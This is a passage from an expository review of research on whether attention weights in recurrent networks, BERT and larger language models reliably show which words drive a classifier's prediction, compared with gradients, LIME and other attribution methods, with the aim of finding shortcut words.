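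Serrano and Smith removed words in different orders until the model's decision changed. Ordering by attention often took fewer removals than a random order, but usually more than ordering by gradients. In each of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional network before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. The recurrent models that attended to individual words often kept their decision until a large share of the words were removed. This happened with every order tried, so it reflects redundancy in the models as well as any weakness of attention.

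They also tested models with no network before the attention layer. These models needed far fewer removals, and attention was generally at least as good a guide as gradients. As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention was more reliable when each position contained information about only one word.

### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained model would produce the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the model reduces 179 weights to a single number, and many different sets of weights will give the same result.

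Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions in which every word had the same weight. On the diabetes records, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.775 to 0.706. It fell by only 0.009 on SST and by even less on the two news tasks. If a model works almost as well with equal weights, it is not surprising that shuffling the weights has little effect. They therefore dropped the news tasks, including the newsgroup task, where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations.

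Next, they trained an "adversary", a complete model trained to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. On SST, its F1 score was 0.823, compared with 0.831 for the original, and the divergence between their attention weights was 0.51, out of a maximum of about 0.69. So a trained model can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention, as Jain and Wallace had suspected.

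Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. If attention picks out informative words, the weights should help this network too. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
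| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped, and the adversary's did much worse on every dataset except the anemia records. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention learns something meaningful about which words matter but does not provide the one true explanation of a prediction.

This evidence is useful but limited for finding shortcuts. If "Spielberg" predicted the label in both the training and test data, weights that emphasized his name would also help the simpler network. The test shows that attention tends to fall on words that predict the label, including spurious ones, but not that the original network used those words.

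The opposite error is also possible, since Pruthi and colleagues showed that a model can depend on a word that receives little attention. In their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recommend using attention to generate hypotheses and then testing them by changing the model. Wang and colleagues apply the same principle to the input by swapping words for synonyms.

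### From recurrent networks to BERT

The 2019 experiments mainly used recurrent networks with one attention layer, or two in some of Serrano and Smith's models. In these networks, all the information that reaches the output layer passes through the final attention average. BERT also adds each position's previous vector to the attention output, so the [CLS] vector may already contain most of what the classifier needs before the last attention layer. We therefore can't infer from the 2019 results how reliable BERT's attention is. However, the main suspected cause of unreliable attention in those experiments, the mixing of information between words before the attention layer, is also present in BERT.

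In a test similar to the equal-weights test, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019, *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*) made all the attention weights in one layer of fine-tuned BERT models equal and left the rest of the model unchanged. This often did not hurt performance. On one small set of sentence pairs, equal weights in the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points. At least some of BERT's attention patterns are therefore unnecessary for the task, and a word that gets a high weight in one of them does not necessarily affect the prediction.

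### Large weights on small vectors

In the earlier calculation for "Spielberg is a good director.", the word with the largest weight contributed little because of its value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed taking the vector's length into account and measuring a word's contribution as:

‖α*f*(*x*)‖ = α × ‖*f*(*x*)‖

Here α is the attention weight, *f*(*x*) is the word's value vector transformed by the head's output matrix, and ‖*f*(*x*)‖ is the length of that transformed vector. In the invented example below, the vectors have only two entries, and the remaining 0.1 of the attention goes to other tokens.

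| Word | Attention weight | Transformed vector | Length | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 0.6 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| good | 0.3 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.0 | 0.6 |

"Spielberg" has twice the weight of "good" but contributes half as much, so counting the length reverses their order.

How often this happens depends on how much the lengths vary. In pretrained BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that a typical vector is between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average length for its head. A vector at the top of that range is only about 1.6 times as long as one at the bottom, which is not enough to reverse weights of 0.6 and 0.3. But in the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

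Rare words also tend to have longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. If this also holds after fine-tuning, attention weights overstate the contribution of words like "is" and understate that of rare names. Wang and colleagues' penalty for rare words would then push such names even further down the list.

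The vector's length still leaves out its direction. A long vector can point in a direction that has no effect on the classifier's output, and two long vectors can cancel each other. To measure how far "good" moves the prediction toward "positive", a researcher also needs to know how later layers use the vector.

### Tokens that absorb attention

BERT's input includes a separator token at the end of each text. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) fed pretrained BERT pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separators. Each input had about 128 tokens, so equal attention to all of them would have given the two separators less than 2%.

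Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply to the current word, since its weights must add up to 1. In one head, for example, the objects of verbs attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. They also used gradients to show that, from layer 5 onward, changing the attention on the separator would barely affect BERT's output. Kobayashi and colleagues later found that the separator's vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so short vectors offset large weights mainly for special tokens and, to a lesser extent, for punctuation.

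The separator's share of attention affects the scores of ordinary words, because they split whatever is left. Suppose "good" gets 40% of the attention that [CLS] gives to ordinary words. If the separator takes 20% of the total, "good" has a weight of 0.32, but if the separator takes 70%, the weight is 0.12. A word's average weight over many reviews therefore depends partly on how much attention the separator took in each one. Researchers could divide by the total attention on ordinary words, but this would give a head that adds almost nothing the same influence as one that adds a lot.

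Newer language models show the same pattern at the start of the text, where it is called an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B went to a marker that opens the text in a typical prompt. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes this to the models' left-to-right design, in which every later token can attend to the first, making it a stable place for surplus attention.

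Barbero and colleagues think sinks help a model by slowing the mixing of information between tokens. When they changed a single word in the input to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the opening marker. They also examined a head that attends sharply to an apostrophe if one comes just before the current token, and otherwise to the marker. The marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest.

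However, an attention sink may carry some content. *BOS Summary* (2026), which is about models that process both images and text, cites evidence that the first token encodes global information that affects the output. Discarding attention to this token as meaningless could therefore be a mistake in some models.

### Different weights with the same output

Another difficulty is that, for long texts, infinitely many sets of attention weights can give exactly the same output from an attention head, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). Suppose a head's value vectors have one entry each, and three words have the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The middle word can therefore look like the least or the most important of the three without any change in the output.

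This generally becomes possible when a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries. BERT-base's value vectors have 64 entries, so the problem does not normally arise for SST-2, where the sentences average about 19 words, but it can for full reviews and long biographies. Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that doesn't affect the head's output. In their Wikipedia texts, this removed the peak of attention on the separator in the middle layers. Effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverged from it as texts got longer.

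The proof means that in a long text, a large weight can have no effect of its own on the head's output. It doesn't show that the model could have produced the other weights, since they would have to come from its queries and keys. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to hand-made weights therefore applies here too.

### Attention to positions that contain several words

By BERT's last layer, the vector at the position of "good" can also contain information from other words, such as "not", so attention to that position can also be attention to those words. Brunner and colleagues found that a word contributes a smaller share of the vector at its own position with each layer, although it usually remains the largest single contributor. Much of the rest comes from nearby words.

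Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back to the original words with a method they named attention rollout. They averaged the weights over the heads in each layer to get a matrix *W*, in which each row shows how one position distributes its attention. Because a layer also keeps each position's old vector, they replaced *W* with:

*A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*

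*I* is the identity matrix, which represents a position keeping its own content. They then multiplied the *A* matrices of all the layers together.

Suppose a model has two layers and the input is [CLS], "not" and "good". In layer 1, "good" gives 0.8 of its attention to "not" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. The adjustment changes the weights for "good" to 0.4 on "not" and 0.6 on itself. In layer 2, [CLS] gives 0.8 of its attention to "good", 0.2 to itself and none to "not". These weights become 0.4 on "good" and 0.6 on [CLS] after the adjustment. The rollout score of "not" is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and that of "good" is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The last layer's attention gives "not" a score of zero, even though information from "not" reaches [CLS] through "good".

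Abnar and Zuidema also tested attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each word to [CLS]. The next table shows the rank correlations between the last layer's scores and two other measures, first for a small transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then for DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2.

| Model | Compared with | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
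|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb model | Replacing each word with an unknown token | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb model | Gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | Gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Rollout made a large difference for the verb model, but in the sentiment classifier all three methods were almost unrelated to gradients. That is discouraging for finding shortcuts in film reviews, although Abnar and Zuidema used only 100 sentences and did not report a word-replacement test for this model. Gradients can also be misleading, so low agreement does not show which method is wrong.

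Rollout also makes strong simplifications. It ignores the lengths and directions of the value vectors, gives each position's old content exactly half the weight, and leaves out the feed-forward sublayers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the scores as describing how information could spread through attention, which may differ from what happens to the model's vectors. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes a more direct measure, which zeroes one word's value vector, keeps the attention weights unchanged, and records how much the vectors at other positions change.

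### How attention can favour uninformative words

Attention can also fall on a meaningless word because the choice of word carries information that the rest of the network can use. In an extreme example from Bai, Liang and colleagues' *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020), a network attends to the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. The later layers could then predict the label from the position of the attention, whatever the words meant. Bai and colleagues called such arrangements combinatorial shortcuts.

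To see whether networks learn them, they added four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDB review. The part of the network that set the attention weights took the whole review as input, but it could assign weight only to the review's first five tokens and the four added ones. Equal weights would give the added tokens 44% of the attention. The table shows their actual share in two versions of the network, one that added up the weighted word vectors and one that processed them with a recurrent convolutional network. It also shows the results of two remedies.

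| Network | Reviews | Ordinary training | Random attention first | Reweighted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | Positive | 68.3% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Simple sum | Negative | 93.5% | 20.6% | 6.7% |
| Recurrent convolutional | Positive | 17.0% | 2.6% | 20.5% |
| Recurrent convolutional | Negative | 85.2% | 15.7% | 20.8% |

With the simple sum, nearly all of the 68.3% in positive reviews went to "A", while in negative reviews the attention went to the other three tokens. The network had apparently computed the label from the full review and encoded it in which token it attended to. "A" probably suited positive reviews because its fixed word vector was slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors of the other three were slightly closer to "bad".

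The first remedy is to train the later layers with random attention weights, so that the choice of word carries no information, and then freeze them while training the attention layer. The second is to multiply each training example's loss by P(*y*)/P(*y* | *m*), where *y* is the label and *m* is the pattern of attention. If half of all reviews are positive but 90% of those with a certain pattern are, a positive review with that pattern gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and a negative one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. After this reweighting, the pattern no longer predicts the label. Both remedies worked well in most cases, but reweighting slightly increased the attention on the added tokens in one of the four cases.

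The experiment makes this behaviour unusually likely, since the first five tokens of a review often contain little information about the reviewer's opinion. But Bai and colleagues found the same problem in a system that picks ten words to explain another model's prediction on an IMDB review. When the system had access to the prediction, it often picked words like "and", and the ten words alone reproduced the prediction only 48.8% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Starting the training with random selections raised this rate to 97.1%.

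None of these networks were transformers. In BERT, a meaningless word can also receive attention because its position has collected information from the rest of the sentence. Either process could put a word like "is" near the top of a list of important words. Researchers who delete that word from the training data would then remove a word that carries information about the rest of the sentence, rather than a shortcut.

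### What fine-tuning changes

If attention reflects what a classifier has learned, fine-tuning should shift attention toward the words that matter for the task. Kovaleva and colleagues compared BERT's attention before and after fine-tuning on seven tasks. Attention changed most in the last two layers for every task except the one using pairs of Quora questions. This gives some support to the common practice of reading attention from the last layer.

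However, most of the attention in that layer did not go to meaningful words. After fine-tuning, [CLS] attended most to the separator in four of the seven tasks, including SST-2, and to punctuation in the other three. Fine-tuning did increase some heads' attention to nouns, the objects of verbs or negation words, but these weights were negligible compared with those on the special tokens. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) suggests that if attention to the separator has no effect, fine-tuning mainly teaches BERT what to ignore.

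Jang, Byun and Shin (2024), in *A Study on How Attention Scores in the BERT Model are Aware*, left out the special tokens to look for changes among ordinary words. For each word in a sentence, they found which other word it attended to most, averaged over the heads in a layer. They counted how often that was a content word, such as a noun or adjective, or a function word, such as "the" or "of". The table shows their normalized scores for the last layer in three tasks.

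| Task | Content words before | Content words after | Function words before | Function words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.27 | 1.12 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 1.37 | 1.17 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 1.13 | 1.15 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Jang and colleagues found that fine-tuning increased attention to function words in the grammar task, as they had expected. The shift toward content words they reported for sentiment was tiny, and they gave no results from repeated training runs. Their findings are compatible with those of Kovaleva and colleagues, because attention can shift among ordinary words even if most of it goes to the separator. But Jang and colleagues counted only the most attended word for each position, across all positions, while the shortcut methods use the weights from [CLS].

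## How far attention agrees with other attribution methods

Another attribution method might be better than attention at identifying the words a model relies on. Wang and colleagues tested this by scoring words with integrated gradients in step 1 and leaving steps 2 and 3 unchanged. The table shows the share of the final words that annotators considered shortcuts.

| Reviews | Scores used in step 1 | Top 10 | Top 50 |
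|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | Attention | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Yelp (restaurants) | Attention | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The number of confirmed shortcuts differs by only one or two per list, and Wang and colleagues concluded that both methods are reasonable choices. But the two methods may have picked different words despite their similar precision. The top 50 for films included 16 confirmed shortcuts with attention and 17 with integrated gradients, and two lists with those counts could have no words in common.

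The later steps can also give different lists the same precision. Suppose each method passes 200 words to step 3, the two groups share no words, and 20 words in each group are shortcuts. If the synonym swaps keep 16 of the 20 shortcuts and 34 of the 180 other words in each group, both final lists have 50 words and a precision of 0.32. The precision depends on how common shortcuts are among the candidates and how well step 3 separates them from the other words. Wang and colleagues could have reported how many words the two lists shared, as they did when they varied the penalty for rare words.

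### Comparing the rankings directly

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) measured agreement between attention and other attribution methods. They fine-tuned DistilBERT and trained a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's on five datasets, then ranked the words in 500 test texts from each dataset. They used raw attention weights for the BiLSTM and attention rollout from [CLS] for DistilBERT.

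Attention was compared with five other methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT scores a word by how far the network's internal values differ from their values for a blank input. SHAP averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. An exact calculation takes too long, so Grad-SHAP approximates it with a method based on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP with one based on DeepLIFT.

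The table shows the average Kendall's τ for DistilBERT. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI.

| Texts | Attention and LIME | Attention and integrated gradients | Attention and DeepLIFT | LIME and integrated gradients | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| IMDB | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| MNLI | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
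| Quora questions | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| SNLI | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Attention agreed only weakly with the other methods. The average τ was 0.17, which means that attention and another method put about 58% of word pairs in the same order. The other methods agreed with one another even less, with an average τ of 0.11, excluding pairs of closely related methods such as DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had a τ of only 0.04 to 0.18.

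In the BiLSTM, attention's average agreement with the other methods was about the same as in the transformer, at 0.18, but the other methods agreed with one another much better, at 0.43. Attention therefore differed from the rest in the BiLSTM but not in the transformer. This makes a low correlation between attention and gradients weaker evidence against attention in BERT than in Jain and Wallace's models.

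### Text length and the choice of measure

As Jain and Wallace acknowledged, noise among unimportant words lowers Kendall's τ, and the effect can be large. Suppose two methods put the same two words first, in the same order, and rank the rest at random. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words. The methods agree on the 37 pairs that include a top word. They agree on about half of the other pairs and disagree on the rest, which roughly cancels out, so τ is about 37/190, or 0.19. In a 200-word review, only 397 of the 19,900 pairs include a top word, and τ falls to about 0.02, even though both methods would still give someone looking for shortcuts the same two words.

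A low average τ can occur whether or not the methods highlight the same words. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of each case. In a sentence from SST-2 with an average τ of 0.01, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically". In a sentence pair from MNLI with an average τ of 0.05, the methods highlighted different words.

Longer texts did not consistently reduce agreement. In both models, attention agreed better with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on IMDB reviews than on the much shorter SST-2 sentences. From SST-2 to IMDB, agreement between LIME and integrated gradients fell from 0.29 to 0.11 in DistilBERT but rose from 0.50 to 0.65 in the BiLSTM. The two datasets differ in more than length. The researchers also left out IMDB reviews of more than 240 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about very long texts.

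Two other correlation measures, Spearman's and Pearson's, gave similar results. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, so words with extreme scores count for more. Its low values suggest that noise among unimportant words doesn't fully explain the low agreement. Comparing only the top few words would better suit a search for shortcuts, but it requires choosing how many to compare. Neely and colleagues also cite research that found widespread disagreement about the top words.

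### Why agreement is weak evidence

Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods. When two rankings differ, their correlation doesn't show which one is wrong, and perhaps neither is. For example, if either "good" or "Spielberg" is enough for a positive label, removing only one of them changes little. A method that measures something other than the effect of removal could reasonably rank both words higher than a removal-based method does.

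Two methods can also agree because they share a fault. For example, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both compare the text with a blank input, so a poor choice of blank input could distort both.

As an alternative, the 2021 paper recommends tests designed to diagnose particular faults in attribution methods. The 2022 paper mainly suggests trying several methods and having people check which explanations match their intuition, possibly alongside such tests. Relying on intuition could mislead people looking for shortcuts, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg warn, a faithful explanation may look odd to people.

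### Planting a shortcut

A better test is to make a model learn a known shortcut and see which methods find it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) presents a procedure for this. It also gives an example of methods disagreeing about the same BERT model. In an SST-2 sentence containing "eastwood", one method gave the name the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model had learned a shortcut from names could not tell from these scores whether it had.

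The researchers used SST-2, IMDB and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted new tokens at random positions, and set the label according to those tokens. This made each dataset 20% larger. They planted three kinds of shortcut, one at a time:

- **Single token:** the token "#0" gives the text one label, and "#1" gives it the other.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third new token is also present.
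- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the second and third kinds, they also added one of the tokens to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the token alone would not identify the texts they had altered.

Next, they checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test sets in which every text contained the shortcut, BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7% for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, which shows that the trained model used the planted tokens. A model trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing, so nothing else in those texts was useful for predicting the label.

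Finally, they scored each attribution method by its precision. For a two-token shortcut, they took the two highest-scoring tokens in each text and calculated what share had been planted. The next table shows the lowest and highest precision for BERT across the nine combinations.

| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector (L2 norm) | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average of the entries | 0.34 | 0.46 |
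| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, blank input of zeros | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, blank input of mask tokens, raw output score | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients, blank input of padding tokens, output probability | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies, removed words replaced by an "unknown" token | 0.59 | 1.00 |

The simplest method did best. The methods in the first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn a word's derivatives into one score. The averages probably did badly because positive and negative derivatives cancel. Derivatives of 3 and −3 average to 0, but the vector they form has length √18, or about 4.2.

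The results of integrated gradients depended heavily on the choice of blank input. For the ordered pair in SST-2, precision was 0.71 with mask tokens and 0.14 with padding tokens, both using the raw output score. Wang and colleagues might therefore have obtained a different list of shortcuts with a different blank input. Neely and colleagues used padding tokens, so some of the low agreement they found in DistilBERT may have come from a poor version of integrated gradients.

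The best method also depended on the model. In a BiLSTM, multiplying the gradient by the input found every single-token shortcut, while the length of the gradient found only about half the tokens in two-token shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy than the BiLSTM's because each layer adds its input to its output.

These shortcuts are easier to detect than most natural ones. The planted tokens always determined the label, whereas a director's name usually appears alongside other evidence and is sometimes misleading. The tokens were also new to the vocabulary, so BERT had not seen them in pretraining. A method that fails this test is a poor choice for BERT, but one that passes could still miss a natural shortcut such as "Spielberg".

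### Testing attention with a known answer

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attention in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, using a test similar to that of Bastings and colleagues, who did not include attention. They randomly labelled 12,000 beer reviews so that nothing in the original text could predict the label. Then they changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A model could do well on these reviews only by using the articles.

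A BiLSTM with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than they would have if attention were spread evenly. Over 11 training runs, articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention.

In a second experiment, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were randomly either all "a" or all "the". The table shows average shares over 11 runs for each version of the data.

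| Location of the informative articles | Informative articles: share of words | Informative articles: share of attention | Uninformative articles: share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 4.1% | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| Second half | 3.8% | 12.0% | about 13% |

When the informative articles were in the second half, the uninformative ones received about as much attention. The results also varied widely between runs. For the first version of the data, the 15.9% figure had a standard deviation of 25.7 points. One model put nearly all its attention on the informative articles, but it didn't when Zhou and colleagues retrained it, even though every run was over 97% accurate. A list of shortcuts based on attention could therefore change with the random seed alone.

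This is probably again because information mixes between words, so the output layer could learn about "the" from the position of "beer" in "the beer". Zhou and colleagues also tested models that first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. Most of these models selected the articles almost perfectly in the first experiment, but in the second they sometimes selected useless articles too.

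Zhou and colleagues did not test a transformer, so these figures do not show how much attention BERT would give the articles. Before any real analysis, they recommend training a model that must use a known feature and checking whether the chosen attribution method finds it. A user of Wang and colleagues' method could do this for BERT by planting a token in the film reviews and checking its rank after step 1.

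### Preferences for certain words and positions

An attribution method can also be biased toward some words regardless of what the model has learned. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) looked for such biases by giving BERT and the newer ModernBERT data with no pattern to learn. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random full stops and commas, labelled them at random, and recorded which token each method scored highest. If a method has no position bias, each of the 20 positions should rank first in about 5% of the texts.

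One study tested LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients, and versions of the last two multiplied by the input. It measured how far the results were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. For position, plain gradients scored 0.39 to 0.53 in BERT, compared with 0.11 to 0.23 for integrated gradients. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on average in two of the three artificial datasets and the same amount in the third, but more bias toward particular tokens.

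In all six combinations of dataset and model, the method whose preferred positions differed most from those of the other methods was also the most biased. The same was true for preferred tokens in four of the six. A method that disagrees with all the others therefore deserves extra suspicion, but agreement among the others doesn't show that they are right, since several methods can prefer the same positions.

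Plain gradients did badly here but well at finding planted tokens. These results can both hold if a strong shortcut outweighs the method's preference for certain positions, and that preference decides the ranking only when the model has found no useful signal. A second experiment by Kamp and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained the models to recognize statements about causes and effects in three-sentence inputs, with the sentences arranged in all six possible orders. The models had F1 scores above 0.98, and most methods favoured one sentence position over another only slightly. For weak shortcuts, such as a name in a few film reviews, the position preference may have an intermediate effect on the ranking.

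The six methods did not include attention, but its tendency to fall on separators, punctuation and first tokens is the same kind of preference. Removing special tokens from the list does not correct a preference for punctuation or for a particular position.

### Comparing attention with random words

In a text with several words of praise, a random selection of words may be enough to preserve a positive prediction. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) therefore compared the words chosen by attention and by gradients with random selections of the same size. In their main experiments, they prompted seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to classify texts. They averaged attention over all layers and heads.

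The test measures how much of a prediction remains when only the 20% of tokens with the highest scores are kept in each text. In one example, the model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty input. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the probability is 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the increase over the empty input. If they preserve more than 46 of 50 random selections do, the method's win rate for that text is 92%. Choosing words at random would give a win rate of about 50%.

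Basu and Chakraborty removed the other tokens either by deleting them or by replacing them with words from other texts. Replacement keeps the text at its normal length but can introduce words that affect the prediction. The table shows the average win rates for SST-2, in percent.

| Model | Attention, deletion | Attention, replacement | Gradients, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
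| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 | 45.5 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 | 52.7 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 51.5 | 46.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 | 56.1 | 47.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 | 53.9 | 40.5 |

When words were deleted, attention did better than gradients for all seven models. But for most models, attention was only slightly better than random selection, especially when words were replaced instead of deleted. Gradients were often worse than random. For Llama 3.1, they sometimes ranked "a" at the start of a sentence above adjectives such as "gorgeous".

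Attention did much better on the longer IMDB reviews in some models. Its win rate was about 95% for Qwen with either kind of removal, but only 44% for GPT-2 with deletion and 38% with replacement. On a set of sentence pairs, attention's win rate for Llama 3.2 was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Researchers who used only one kind of removal could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which they chose.

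Changing the instructions in the prompt also changed attention's win rate for GPT-2 on SST-2, from 43% to 73%. GPT-2 was right only 52% of the time with the standard prompt, so there may have been little reasoning for any method to explain. These results don't transfer directly to a classifier fine-tuned on thousands of reviews.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested BERT, and found that the methods ranked differently on short and long film reviews. They reported the share of texts in which each method did significantly better than random selection. On the short reviews in SST-2, this was 11.4% for LIME and 0% for attention, gradients and integrated gradients. On the longer reviews in IMDB, it was 57.4% for gradients, 33.2% for attention, and 0% for LIME and integrated gradients.

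The 0% scores are weaker evidence against attention than they seem. With 100 random selections per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If Basu and Chakraborty corrected for multiple tests across all 500 texts, no text could count as significant unless at least 50 had that p-value. Attention could then have outperformed every random selection in up to 49 of the SST-2 sentences and still have scored 0%.

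In three models, win rates had almost no correlation with the overlap between the selected words and the words people had marked as important, for either attention or gradients. This is further evidence against choosing an attribution method because the words it selects look sensible.

### The case for using other methods

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that researchers who want to know which input words matter most should use gradients, word removal or similar methods instead of attention. These methods address that question directly and usually follow the whole calculation from the input words to the output. An attention weight describes only one step, in which each position may already contain information from several words. They also point out that researchers often test attention by comparing it with gradients, and that if gradients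 are the standard, it would be simpler to use them from the start.

Most of this research used text classifiers, which often work nearly as well with equal attention weights, so the results might not apply to tasks where attention matters more, such as translation. But Bastings and Filippova cite a study in which other attribution methods were also better than attention at matching words with their translations. They still consider attention worth studying to learn what different heads do, and accept that it may be useful for other purposes.

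The later tests with planted shortcuts support only part of Bastings and Filippova's argument. For BERT, the length of the gradient was excellent at finding the planted tokens, but some versions of integrated gradients missed most of them. Even a method designed for attribution therefore needs settings that suit the model. Bastings and Filippova also warn that some of these methods are unreliable, and that a score for each word can't fully explain a non-linear model.

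### The case for attention on grounds of cost

Wang and colleagues chose attention partly for its speed. A forward pass runs the model from input to output, and a backward pass then computes the gradients. The table gives the number of passes needed to score every word in a 20-word sentence.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Removing each word in turn | 21 | 0 |
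| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| LIME, 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 0 |

For the 67,349 training sentences in SST-2, attention needs 67,349 forward passes and LIME needs about 67 million. The difference in compute is larger still for a model with billions of parameters. Basu and Chakraborty left integrated gradients out of their tests on models with at least 7 billion parameters because of its memory requirements.

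Saving computation is a good reason to prefer attention to LIME or integrated gradients, but a weak reason to prefer it to plain gradients. Bastings and Filippova note that a forward and a backward pass are still very efficient, and that computing gradients takes one line of code in common software. Neither the length of a gradient nor an attention weight shows which label a word supports, so Wang and colleagues could have added their signs to gradients in the same way.

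Attention can also be combined with gradients. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiply each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which a label's score rises as that weight increases. They set negative gradients to zero and average the results over all layers and heads. In their simplest version, a word's score is the average for attention from [CLS] to that word.

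For "Spielberg is a good director.", these are the same products as in the first worked example, and the product for "good" is much larger than the one for "Spielberg". The calculation needs a backward pass, so it takes about as much computation as plain gradients.

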